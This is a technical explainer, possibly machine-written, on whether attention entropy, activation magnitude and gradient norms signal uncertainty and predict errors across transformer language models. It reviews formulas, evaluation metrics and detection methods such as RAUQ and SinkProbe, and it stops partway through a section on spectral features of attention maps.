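# Attention entropy, gradient norms and activation magnitudes as signals of uncertainty across transformer models

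## What uncertainty is and when two models share a signal of it

Uncertainty quantification for large language models is the study of how much trust a model's answer deserves. Many methods use only the text a model produces or the probabilities of its words. Others use the model's internal computation. Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a neural network built from a stack of similar layers. Every transformer has attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the words before it. It also has activations, the internal vectors that carry information from layer to layer, and gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each of the model's parameters. Researchers have proposed the entropy of the attention weights, the size of the activations and the norm of the gradients as signs of uncertainty.

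Since these quantities exist in every transformer, a developer who finds that spread-out attention tends to accompany wrong answers in one model might ask whether the same measurement can be read the same way in another, without first collecting and grading that model's answers. "Canonical uncertainty features" refers to the hypothesis that some set of measurements allows this. Most of the evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, because the measurements require access to a model's internals, which commercial services rarely give.

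### One token's path through a transformer

A model given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, typically a few thousand numbers long. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes the next steps as a series of additions to each vector. The running total for each token is its residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. The model predicts the next word from the stream of the last token, "is".

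A layer begins with attention, which several heads carry out in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current state of "is", and a key vector and a value vector from every token up to and including "is". The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for that key's token. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1:

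a = softmax(Kᵀq / √dₖ)

Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of a head's attention weights aᵢ, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ. It is zero when the head puts all its weight on one token, such as "Australia", and reaches its maximum, log n, when the head weights n tokens equally.

The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the stream. Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). It multiplies the updated vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. Information passes between tokens only in the attention step; the MLP treats each token separately. After layer ℓ the stream holds

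h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + attention update + MLP update

Activation magnitude is the length of this vector, ‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most current models normalize a copy of the vector to a standard size before each attention and MLP step. The attention heads and the MLP work on this copy, and normalization doesn't change the length of the vector in the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities, perhaps 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney". The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

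A gradient norm needs a backward pass in addition to the forward pass described above. The developer chooses a quantity at the output, such as the probability of "Canberra" or a training loss, and the backward pass uses the chain rule to compute its derivative with respect to every parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, the result is a vector of seven billion derivatives, and the gradient norm is the vector's Euclidean length. Using only one layer's derivatives gives the norm for that layer.

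| Signal | Where it is read | Passes | What the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | Next-token probabilities | Forward | Token probabilities |
| Attention entropy | The weights of each head | Forward | Attention weights |
| Activation magnitude | Residual stream after a layer | Forward | Hidden states |
| Gradient norm | Derivatives with respect to the weights | Forward and backward | The full model |

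### Output entropy, two kinds of uncertainty, and error

The word "uncertainty" covers several quantities that can change independently. The easiest to obtain is output entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p. If the probability splits evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney", output entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and at 97 to 3 it falls to 0.13. High output entropy can occur without any doubt about the facts, because a model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

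Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. "Name a city in France" has many good answers, and more training data would not reduce their number. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as with a question about a village that the training data barely covers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) suggests abstaining when uncertainty is aleatoric and retrieving documents or training further when it is epistemic.

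Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, review attempts to make the distinction formal. The most common one treats the model's weights, θ, as unknown. Many settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well, and each makes its own prediction for a question x. The entropy of their averaged prediction then splits into two terms:

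H[y | x] = E_θ[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The expectation on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I measures how much the predictions disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are only two equally plausible settings of the weights. If both give "Canberra" and "Sydney" even odds, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one gives "Canberra" a probability of 1 and the other gives "Sydney" a probability of 1, the total is again 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic. A developer normally has only one setting of the weights. In the second case, that single model's output entropy is zero, even though it has an even chance of being wrong.

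This is one reason to look beyond the output for epistemic uncertainty, and it also shows why such uncertainty is hard to measure. Training many versions of a large model is rarely practical, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that the mutual information has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses the variance of a predicted probability instead of its entropy, and estimates the epistemic part of that variance from the gradient of a single model.

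Researchers use these terms more loosely than the formula suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that they define epistemic uncertainty through densities, information or variances, which are distinct mathematical quantities. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the setting. Liang and colleagues explain that two classes may overlap when a model has one feature and separate once it has a second, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric becomes epistemic. A claim that a signal "captures epistemic uncertainty" therefore means little unless it specifies the formula and the setting.

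The chance of being wrong depends on the world as well as on the model. A model that gives "Sydney" as Australia's capital with a probability of 0.97 has low output entropy and is wrong. Liang and colleagues show a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, repeatedly giving the same wrong result when its answers to a math question are sampled. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found confident errors even where the model had the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that confident errors made up 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite having the correct knowledge, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

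Farquhar and colleagues separate arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, from consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data. In their example of an arbitrary error, a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Variation between samples can reveal this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model repeats every time. Confident errors may come partly from how developers train and grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both steps reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

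Uncertainty has no ground-truth labels, so researchers usually test their signals against whether the model's answer is correct, as did 146 of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed. The literature therefore contains much more evidence on whether a signal predicts errors than on which kind of uncertainty it measures.

### AUROC and calibration error

The usual measure of how well a signal finds errors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) writes it as a count over all pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score.

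Suppose a model gives five answers. The two wrong ones have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three correct ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random score would give about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0. If the ranking were reversed, so that correct answers tended to have the higher scores, the AUROC would be 0.17. An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore indicates a real relationship with the opposite sign.

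AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all five by ten would leave it at 0.83. Calibration depends on the values themselves. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. A model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between AUROC and calibration error was generally low and sometimes close to zero.

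The difference matters for internal signals because they are not probabilities. Attention entropy is measured in nats, and activation magnitude has no upper limit. AUROC can use the raw values of either signal, but a meaningful calibration error requires first converting them into probabilities of error, and fitting that conversion requires graded answers.

### The usual comparison scores

Researchers have to compare a new signal with the scores they already have. The one that takes the least compute is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. Long answers get low products just because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which here gives 0.87.

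Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, removes the effect of wording. It samples several answers to the same question (ten in their experiments), groups those that entail each other, and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten phrasings of "Paris" form one group, so the entropy is zero. If five answers mean Paris and five mean Lyon, the entropy is about 0.69 nats.

P(True) comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model generates an answer, then receives a second prompt asking whether that answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True".

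Results for these scores vary widely. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for P(True) across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2 generation. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives averages of 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.65 for sequence likelihood. Grünefeld and colleagues tested four models on the same question set and measured 0.55 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for P(True), the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' ranking. An AUROC depends on the whole experiment, including the models, the prompts and the rule for marking an answer correct. Liang and colleagues add that papers often leave that rule implicit. It is therefore safest to compare signals that were measured in the same experiment.

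Internal signals are appealing in large part because they take little compute. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists semantic entropy as requiring one model run per sample and a separate language-inference model. Attention entropy and activation magnitude need one forward pass, and a gradient norm adds a backward pass.

Internal signals might also carry more information than the output, since a model computes its output from its internal states. To test this, Liang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct, on successively larger sets of features. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, features of the sampled meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, adding hidden states to 0.908, and adding the separate contributions of attention heads and MLPs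 to 0.910. The gain over the output is modest, and these probes used far more information than a single number such as a vector's length.

### Five claims about a shared signal

"The signal works in both models" can mean several things. From the least demanding to the most, the claims are:

1. Both models allow the computation of the signal.
2. The signal predicts error in both models after refitting in each.
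3. The signal points the same way in both, so that a higher value goes with more errors in each.
4. One threshold serves both models.
5. The same mechanism produces the signal in both.

A shared architecture guarantees only that the signal can be computed in both models. The other claims need evidence, and the five answers from the AUROC example show that some can hold while others fail. In the table below, model A has the scores given earlier, model B has the same scores multiplied by ten, and model C has them reversed.

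| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.9, 0.4 | 9, 4 | 0.1, 0.6 |
| Correct answers | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 |
| AUROC, reading high as doubtful | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| AUROC after refitting the sign | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Answers above a threshold of 0.5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

After refitting for each model, the signal looks equally informative in all three. As uncertainty rises, the signal moves in the same direction in models A and B, but a threshold chosen for A flags every answer from B. In C the direction is reversed, so a developer who interpreted the signal as in A would distrust the correct answers.

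Replication means a method works in a second model after a researcher refits it there. Transfer means a rule fitted on one model works on another model's signals without refitting. A shared direction is a minimal form of transfer because it carries over only a sign, while a shared threshold also carries over a number.

Much of the published evidence across models is replication, where the same method is repeated on each model separately. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) reports that probes trained on attention features in a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model predicted correctness well above chance in each. This does not show whether a probe trained on one model would work on another. Each probe has one weight per attention head, and the models have different numbers of heads, so a probe from one cannot run on another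 without some way of matching heads. In *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), "transfer" refers to new datasets and tasks, with the model held fixed.

Even within one model, a probe can perform much worse when reused on new questions than when refitted to them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on three other question sets. Across eight models, the probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66 without refitting and between 0.61 and 0.96 after refitting on each set. Information about correctness was always present, but its direction in the model's internal space had changed. Reuse across models also faces the problem of scale, and Grünefeld and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the gradient-based estimates of three models did no better than chance on a fourth.

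A claim about mechanism needs a different type of evidence, since two signals can correlate with error for unrelated reasons. Liang and colleagues point to intervention as a test, because changing a signal that plays a causal part should change the model's behavior. If two models share a mechanism, corresponding changes should have corresponding effects in both. Even a shared mechanism would not guarantee a common threshold, because it could operate at different scales in the two models, so the top items in the list are not strictly ordered.

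The phrase "canonical uncertainty features" has no settled definition. In interpretability research, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "canonical" for a unique and complete list of the smallest features into which a model's activations divide. For uncertainty signals, a sensible minimum is a shared direction, meaning that a higher value indicates more doubt in every model or less doubt in every model. Replication alone is too weak a requirement, because a high value could still indicate doubt in one model and confidence in another, and a developer would need graded answers from every new model to find out which. With a reliable direction, the developer could rank a new model's answers from most to least doubtful without grading any, but would still need a threshold to decide how many to reject.

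## Attention entropy: measuring it and what it predicts

Attention entropy has a value for every head at every token. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, has 672 heads, so a 20-token answer produces 13,440 entropies. To get a single score for the answer, a researcher has to decide which values to use, how to combine them and how to correct for the length of the text. These choices affect how well the score predicts errors, and sometimes whether a high score is associated with wrong answers or correct ones.

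### The formula and the effect of length

For one head in one layer, let aₜⱼ be the weight on token j while the head processes token t. The entropy at t is

H = −Σⱼ aₜⱼ log aₜⱼ

where j runs over the T tokens to which the head can attend.

Some researchers instead measure how far the weights are from being equal, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution gives each token a weight of 1/T, so the divergence simplifies to

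KL = Σⱼ aₜⱼ log(aₜⱼ / (1/T)) = log T − H

For a fixed T, the two measures contain the same information with opposite signs. High entropy means low divergence.

Both depend on length. A head that spreads its weights evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of log 100, or 4.61 nats. Over 1,000 tokens the figure is 6.91, although the weights are perfectly even in both cases. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, divide entropy by log T, which gives 1 at either length. This fixes the maximum, but heads that concentrate on a few tokens still change with length:

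| Head's weights | Measure | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all tokens | Entropy | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| | Entropy ÷ log T | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | KL from uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Even over ten tokens | Entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| | Entropy ÷ log T | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| | KL from uniform | 2.30 | 4.61 |

For the head that always uses ten tokens, raw entropy stays the same, while normalized entropy falls by a third and KL divergence doubles. No single formula removes the effect of length for both heads, so it is safest to compare texts of equal length. Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem by ranking tokens only against others in the same response. When lengths differ, researchers can at least test how well length alone predicts errors.

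### Attention sinks

In many heads, the first token receives much of the attention weight regardless of its content, and is called an attention sink. Suppose a head can attend to four tokens and gives 0.90 to the first and about 0.033 to each of the others. Its entropy is 0.43 nats, or 31% of the maximum of 1.39, which looks like focused attention. If a researcher drops the first token and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, each becomes one third. The entropy is then 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens, so the same head looks completely unfocused.

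A standard identity connects the two readings. If s is the weight on the sink and H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling, then

H = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) + (1 − s) H_rest

In the example, the terms that depend only on s contribute 0.33 nats. The other three tokens contribute 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.11 nats, because the formula multiplies their entropy by the small weight they share. Putting all of the remaining 0.10 on one token would lower the head's entropy only from 31% of the maximum to 23%. Lowering the sink's weight from 0.90 to 0.80, with the rest still spread evenly, would raise it to 52%. In a head with a strong sink, entropy therefore mostly reflects the sink's weight.

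As Kim, Shin and Park (2026) explain in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, softmax makes sinks likely because the attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Sinks also tend to accompany massive activations, which are hidden-state coordinates far larger than usual.

The size of the sink depends on the architecture. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on a learned gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next, a production model, uses this design. If two heads had these shares and spread the rest evenly over 99 other tokens, their normalized entropies would be 68% and 99%. A threshold set on a model without gates would flag the second head as unusually diffuse, even though both heads spread their attention evenly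 over the other tokens.

Dropping the first token solves this problem but discards s, which may itself predict errors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) introduces SinkProbe, a classifier trained to predict whether an answer is wrong from the highest few sink scores in every head. A token's sink score in a head is the average weight it receives from itself and the tokens after it. SinkProbe was compared with six other attention-based methods, not including attention entropy, on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven question sets. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, usually by less than 2%.

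The highest-scoring token was almost always in the prompt and was typically the start-of-text marker. The detector was noticeably more accurate when it used two to five sinks per head instead of one, and the lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer. Researchers can keep all this information by recording s and H_rest separately, since together they determine H.

Neither number includes the value vectors that the weights multiply. The start marker often has a small value vector, so a head can give it 0.90 of the weight and add almost nothing to the residual stream. In the SinkProbe experiments, the middle layers that mattered most to the classifier also had the largest differences in attention output size between wrong and correct answers. The pattern did not hold in every layer, and the experiments did not test whether changing the sinks would change the answers.

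### A probe with one feature per head

Van Dijk provides the most direct evidence on attention entropy in several models, using KL divergence from uniform without dividing by log T. Each model answered questions by always choosing its most probable next token. Van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the answer's tokens to get one feature per head. A logistic regression then estimated the probability that the answer was correct from these features, with a lasso penalty that sets the coefficients of many heads to zero.

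The tests used TriviaQA, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and two further question sets. HotpotQA requires combining facts from a supplied text, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. The AUROC differed most between models on GSM8K:

| Question set | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
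| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

Answer length explains some of this, but probably not most of it. For Llama on TriviaQA, length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.36, which means longer answers were more often wrong. Reversing the sign gives 0.64, still well below the probe's 0.835.

The 0.945 for Qwen on GSM8K is harder to interpret. The experiment capped solutions at 256 tokens, so any solution that was cut off would be both long and wrong. A probe could detect these cases through length, because log T − H tends to grow with T. Van Dijk reports no length baseline for GSM8K. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral have the same AUROC, accuracy and calibration error to three decimals, which may be a copying mistake.

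On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the probe scores 0.78 and semantic entropy scores 0.70. The semantic entropy figure comes from another paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. The probe was also trained on graded answers, which semantic entropy does not need.

### Choosing tokens, heads and layers

The probe's accuracy depended on which tokens supplied the features. For Llama on TriviaQA, features from the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, features from the answer alone gave 0.871, and features from both gave 0.822. Some of the information was therefore available before the model wrote anything. Van Dijk suggests this part may reflect aleatoric uncertainty from ambiguous prompts. More simply, the prompt may reveal the question's topic or difficulty. Adding the prompt to the answer lowered the score, probably because averaging over both diluted the signal from the more informative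 answer tokens.

Van Dijk's results give only weak support for measuring entropy at names alone, though names and numbers are a natural place to look for factual errors. Among the 1% of answer words with the highest divergence, 73% were named entities, which van Dijk takes as evidence that the signal is strongest at factual tokens. But named entities made up 67% of the whole sample (961 of 1,445 words), so they were only slightly overrepresented, and the top 1% contains only about 15 words.

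Heads turned out to be largely interchangeable. The full set of features gave an AUROC of 0.858 in these tests, which van Dijk again ran only on Llama and TriviaQA:

| Change to the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Without the 5 most important heads | 0.857 |
| Without the 10 most important heads | 0.853 |
| Without the 20 most important heads | 0.862 |
| Without the 50 most important heads | 0.872 |
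| Without the early layers | 0.849 |
| Without the middle layers | 0.844 |
| Without the late layers | 0.862 |
| Maximum over tokens instead of mean | 0.795 |

Removing the top 50 heads raised the AUROC slightly, which suggests that many heads contain overlapping information, rather than a few carrying the signal, and that the full probe was somewhat overfitted. Middle layers mattered most, but only by 0.014. Differences of that size are hard to interpret because the paper's own figures for Llama on TriviaQA range from 0.835 to 0.871 across experiments that all use the answer's tokens. Only replacing the mean with the maximum had a large effect. The probe also selected different heads in different models, and no head position was common to all three.

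Without a probe, a researcher has to combine the heads by a fixed rule, and the order of operations changes the result. Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in a layer and then compute one entropy. Others compute an entropy for each head and average the results. Averaging the weights first gives an entropy that reflects both the spread within each head and the disagreement between heads. For example, if one head puts all its weight on one token and a second head puts all its weight on another, the average of their entropies is zero, but the entropy of their average weights is 0.69 nats.

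### Scores that average over heads

A developer without graded answers cannot train a probe, but can average attention entropy over heads and treat a high value as a warning. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested this rule on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with weights quantized to 4 bits (stored at reduced precision) to fit on a small graphics card. The models did not write the answers, since each benchmark supplied correct and incorrect ones. The score for each answer was the attention entropy at its last token, averaged over heads in the first, middle or last layer.

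The results depended heavily on the benchmark. Each HaluEval-QA question came with a passage, while TruthfulQA, FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and a set of simple synthetic statements came without one.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA, with a passage | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| FEVER | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
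| Synthetic statements | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

Each of these figures comes from the best of the three layers, chosen on the same data, so they are somewhat optimistic. The first layer was best for every model on HaluEval-QA but for none on the other benchmarks. Linear probes on hidden states reached at least 0.904 on all four, so the models' internal states distinguished correct from incorrect answers where attention entropy did not.

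Aiersilan explains the HaluEval-QA result by proposing that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer and spreads out when it doesn't. But the effect appears in the first layer, which suggests a more superficial cause. In that layer, each token's vector contains only the token's identity, so the attention weights depend on which tokens the text contains and their positions, and cannot reflect whether the model has understood the passage. They might reflect whether the last word of the answer also occurs in the passage, or a difference in wording or length between the correct answers and the hallucinated ones, which a language model wrote. The study did not normalize entropy for length or compare answers of similar length.

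Providing a passage also doesn't guarantee that attention entropy will be a strong signal. HotpotQA provides text too, but van Dijk's trained probe did slightly worse on it than on TriviaQA, which provides none.

Another way to combine the values is to measure how much they vary from layer to layer. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) averages the entropy over the heads of each layer, then takes the standard deviation across layers. For example, three layers with entropies of 1, 2 and 3 nats have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while three layers with 2 nats each have the same mean but a standard deviation of zero. The hypothesis is that sound reasoning keeps attention steady across layers, while failure makes it erratic.

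The tests covered two small models from one family, on math problems only. A logistic regression on attention features was compared with one on output entropy and output probability:

| Test | Output features | Attention features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 0.582 | 0.658 |

The gains of 0.01 to 0.08 come from the whole group of attention features, including the mean and maximum entropy, so they do not show how much the variation between layers contributed. These scores come from a classifier trained on graded answers, although More and Pawar call the measure unsupervised. The test of the 3-billion-parameter model used only 254 problems.

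### Whether doubt spreads attention or concentrates it

The intuition behind attention entropy is that a model without the relevant knowledge cannot identify which tokens matter and so spreads its attention. Van Dijk starts from this expectation but also proposes that a confident error might come from attention concentrated on misleading tokens. The results fit the second idea better. Wrong answers had higher divergence than correct ones at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and the gap grew with the percentile, so their most concentrated attention was more concentrated than that of correct answers.

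Answer length could have produced part of this result. With a 30-token prompt, a head that puts all its weight on one token has a divergence of 3.5 nats at the fourth token of the answer and 4.1 at the thirtieth. Wrong answers on TriviaQA tended to be longer, so they had more opportunity to reach high values. Repeating the comparison at equal T would show whether length contributed.

The quantized models showed the opposite pattern on HaluEval-QA, with higher entropy in wrong answers. In More and Pawar's classifier, a high maximum entropy predicted failure, while the mean had the opposite sign in the same classifier. Because the two features overlap, the mean's sign could differ if it were used alone. The maximum also rises with length when entropy is not normalized, so it may partly identify long solutions.

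These findings concern different tokens, layers and tasks, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But they do mean there is no general rule that high attention entropy indicates doubt, even for models of similar size. High AUROCs from trained probes do not establish such a rule, because a probe can give one head a positive weight and another a negative one. Van Dijk also cautions that the results do not reduce to a rule about high divergence in a particular head.

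Attention entropy also differs from uncertainty about the next token. In Qwen3 reasoning text, Li and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between attention entropy and output entropy across 97,995 tokens, so either measure accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other. For example, the next token can be hard to predict in a calculation step that draws on just two numbers, or easy to predict in a routine transition that draws on many earlier tokens. Li and colleagues interpret attention entropy as a measure of how much of the context supports a token, not as a direct measure of difficulty.

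Entropy also depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens receive them. When a head attends less to one token, entropy can rise or fall depending on how the remaining weight is distributed. Suppose a head gives 0.7 to the preceding token and 0.3 to a sink, for an entropy of 0.61 nats. If the weight on the preceding token drops to 0.1 and the other 0.9 goes to the sink, entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If the other 0.9 is spread evenly over nine other tokens, entropy rises to 2.30 nats.

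### Attention to the preceding token

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), which directly measures drops in attention to the preceding token. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B answers a question about what King Henry is holding in a portrait. One head in the 29th layer gives substantial weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at the incorrect word "falcon", where the weight drops sharply. Most other heads give the preceding token little weight at any point.

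The method turns this observation into a score in five steps:

1. For each head, record the weight that every answer token gives to the token before it.
2. In each layer, select the head with the highest average weight.
3. Set the confidence of the first token, c₁, to its probability p₁. For each later token, compute cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁, where aᵢ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token and α is a constant between 0 and 1.
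4. Average −log cᵢ over the answer to get the layer's uncertainty.
5. Take the highest uncertainty among the layers in the middle third of the model.

Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and α is 0.2. If the second token gives the first an attention weight of 0.7, the second token's confidence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, and the layer's uncertainty is 0.26. With the same token probabilities but a weight of 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.23 and the uncertainty rises to 0.78. Because the formula multiplies by cᵢ₋₁, if a model guesses one word and then confidently continues from it, the later words also get lower confidence.

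RAUQ doesn't need graded answers to the questions it runs on, and it adds less than 1% to the running time. Less attention to the preceding token always counts as more uncertainty. RAUQ selects attention heads by a rule rather than by position, so it can run on models with different numbers of heads. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on nine models and 12 datasets for question answering, summarization and translation, and it usually ranked first or second among the methods they compared.

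Much of RAUQ's accuracy comes from the token probabilities. The main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much average answer quality improves as the most uncertain answers are removed, with 0 for random removal and 1 for ideal removal. For Llama-3.1 8B, an earlier score based on attention alone averaged 0.069. Restricting it to answer tokens raised the average to 0.101, and using only the selected heads raised it to 0.144. The full RAUQ score, which includes token probabilities and the recurrence, reached 0.413. Removing attention from the formula often made the results substantially worse, so the attention weights add useful information, but they are not a strong signal alone.

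RAUQ sets α to 0.2 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, it sets α to 0.9 and replaces the token probability with a score based on output entropy. The errors that RAUQ missed were mostly common misconceptions.

It is less clear whether the choice of head matters. When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads of a layer, the difference between correct and incorrect answers largely disappeared. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) compared selecting one head with averaging over all heads within the full RAUQ formula, using six instruction-tuned models. Averaging gave a higher AUROC in five models and a lower one in the sixth, with every difference below 0.01. Selecting a special head may therefore make little difference once the formula includes token probabilities.

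Hajji and colleagues also separated two kinds of error. Semantic entropy worked best for questions about facts the model had not learned or entities that did not exist. Versions of RAUQ that used attention to the input worked better for passages that contradicted themselves or lacked the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on one set of self-contradictory passages, AUROC was 0.722 for RAUQ with attention to the input, 0.709 for the original RAUQ and 0.469 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy can miss such errors when the model misreads a passage the same way in every sample.

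A version that averaged the weights over all earlier tokens, not just the input, also scored 0.722, so the result doesn't establish that attention to the passage reveals whether the model used it. Attention weights add up to 1, so this average depends only on the number of tokens and how much weight the current token gives to itself, and it contains almost no information about where attention went. The parameter α was also tuned on benchmarks that were then used for evaluation. The advantage over semantic entropy on these passages is large, but its cause remains uncertain.

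### Spectral features of attention maps

Entropy describes how one token distributes its attention over others. Spectral features also use how much attention each token receives, which can be computed from the same weights. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) treat a head's attention weights as a graph, with tokens as nodes and weights as link strengths. They hypothesize that hallucinations accompany bottlenecks in information flow through this graph.

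The weights form a matrix A with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token that receives attention. A small example with four tokens is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 attends to | 1.00 | | | |
| Token 2 attends to | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| Token 3 attends to | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Token 4 attends to | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

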